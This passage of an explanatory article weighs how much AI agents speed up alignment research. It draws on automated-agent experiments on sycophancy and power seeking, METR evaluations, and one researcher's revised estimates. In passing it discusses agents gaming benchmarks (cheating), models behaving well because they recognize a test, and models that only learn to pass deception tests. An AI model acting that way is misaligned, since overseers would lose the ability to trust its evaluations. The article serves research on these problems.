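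They came closer to testing complementarity by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two kinds of run performed about equally well, so the human suggestions did not detectably help. But each researcher contributed only a written idea at the start, and one who followed the results and redirected the agents every few hours might have added more.

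This is automation, since the agents did the research and made the decisions along the way. People chose which failures to study, which benchmarks represent them, how to combine the scores and what counts as cheating. These choices matter considerably because the agents will pursue whatever the benchmarks reward. Ashby's owner had a similar role in building a thermostat. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should keep choosing the benchmarks, while agents search for methods that people then refine.

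The agents' ideas became slightly less varied as their scores rose. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, respectively. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that agents' ideas will converge, but the judge was itself a language model, and a novel method may not be effective.

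The experiment shows that AI can do useful alignment research with little human help when people can already measure the problem. It provides less evidence about how far to trust a model that might behave well because it recognizes a test. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. They contrast these failures with problems such as scalable oversight, or finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers, where people would have trouble scoring a proposed solution.

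### One safety researcher's estimate, revised

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is by a researcher working on parameter decomposition, which breaks a neural network's parameters into simpler parts in order to understand it. The researcher used to think that speeding up safety research tenfold would require AI capable enough to be very dangerous, because good ideas were the bottleneck and only a very capable AI would produce them.

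The researcher then noticed that much of the team's time went into testing ideas. The team would run many versions of an experiment with different settings, study the graphs, guess what had gone wrong and run more. An AI could do most of this work even if it never had good ideas of its own. The researcher expected that 6 to 12 months of work on better tools, without better models, would make progress 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Progress had perhaps already sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the previous month or two.

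The researcher thought the potential for automation depended mostly on how conceptual or empirical the work was. Parameter decomposition seemed more conceptual than most safety research, so other projects should gain even more from automation.

Two months later, after the team had moved from toy models to real ones, the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret, so the team spent more time deciding which experiment to run. The subject and the people were the same, but slower, less clear feedback had removed much of the expected gain. These figures are one person's forecasts, not measurements, but alignment research that starts with small, quick experiments may benefit less from AI as it gets closer to the systems people are worried about.

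### How well AI judges research on its own

If AI had excellent research judgment, researchers could make better decisions by following its advice, even if their own judgment didn't improve. Several evaluations in 2026 tested how close AI is to having such judgment.

Progress is very fast on tasks with checkable answers. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and in its original results, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks for METR's November 20 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

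The same update includes tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a common job in safety research. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This kind of test resembles conceptual alignment research, but it uses human ratings as the answer key, and those may be wrong.

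AI is improving at these tasks too. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" that METR set, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Presumably, METR would not use every design that clears that bar. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Earlier tests of individual models gave similar results. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

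AI also does less well on a company's everyday research than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations but not METR's measurements, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled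 in seven months.

All these judgments about what AI can't do may soon be out of date. Chen's automated researchers used Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Why capabilities research may gain more

The best evidence of a large effect on research comes from capabilities work at one company and concerns well-specified tasks. Separately, the research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics that mostly measure programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated in the same way where correct answers are harder to verify. For alignment research as a whole, nobody has published an estimate comparable to METR's.

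AI assistance could speed up alignment research and still leave everyone worse off if it speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose that, without assistance, it would take 24 months to reach a dangerous level of capability and 24 months to complete the alignment research needed to handle it. If assistance makes capabilities research twice as fast and alignment research 1.5 times as fast, the danger arrives in 12 months and the solution in 16. Developers would then have the dangerous system for four months without the solution.

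People who are hopeful about automation reply that much alignment work is empirical. Chen and colleagues improved ten kinds of behavior that developers care about, using a model that could read the literature and run experiments without trouble. Researchers also test monitoring systems, search for hidden behavior in models and measure whether safety training survives further training. Agents can speed up much of this work, and better experiments can give people more evidence to use when reasoning about conceptual questions. OpenAI similarly says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

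Capabilities research, like alignment research, depends on judgment. The choice of a new research direction is hard to score in either field, so a shortage of good ideas may eventually slow both.

Part of the apparent gap may come from what people can measure. If AI had made alignment researchers twice as good at framing questions, no benchmark would show it, so the absence of a measured gain in judgment is weak evidence that there is no gain. Still, a developer deciding how long to delay a model can't rely on an improvement that nobody has detected.

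The reply about empirical work is strongest for the alignment failures that today's models already show, and weaker for decisions about what the experiments imply. A team could use AI agents to reduce deception on every available benchmark and still have to judge whether the next model is honest or has only learned to pass the tests. Faster experiments would give the team more results to consider but would not settle that question.

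### The trial nobody has run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to work with or without AI on open alignment questions and measured the quality of their judgment. The studies at companies measure output, Chen and colleagues tested agents working mostly alone, and METR's judgment tasks compare AI with people, so none of them measures how well an experienced researcher judges with AI's help.

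METR's tasks could provide much of what such a trial needs. Researchers could rate half of a set of conceptual arguments alone and the other half with an AI assistant, with a coin flip deciding which half came first. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how much the assistant helped, and adding the AI's own ratings would test whether researchers and AI together do better than either alone. The same researchers could also design evaluations with and without AI, and METR's staff could judge them without knowing which were AI-assisted.

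The AI's evaluation designs have so far been of little use on their own, so people may still have something to add to this task. That may soon change, given how quickly the models have approached METR's bar. If researchers wait until AI clearly outperforms them at designing evaluations, they can still measure how much it helps, but they can no longer learn how well a person and an AI worked together when the person was the better judge.
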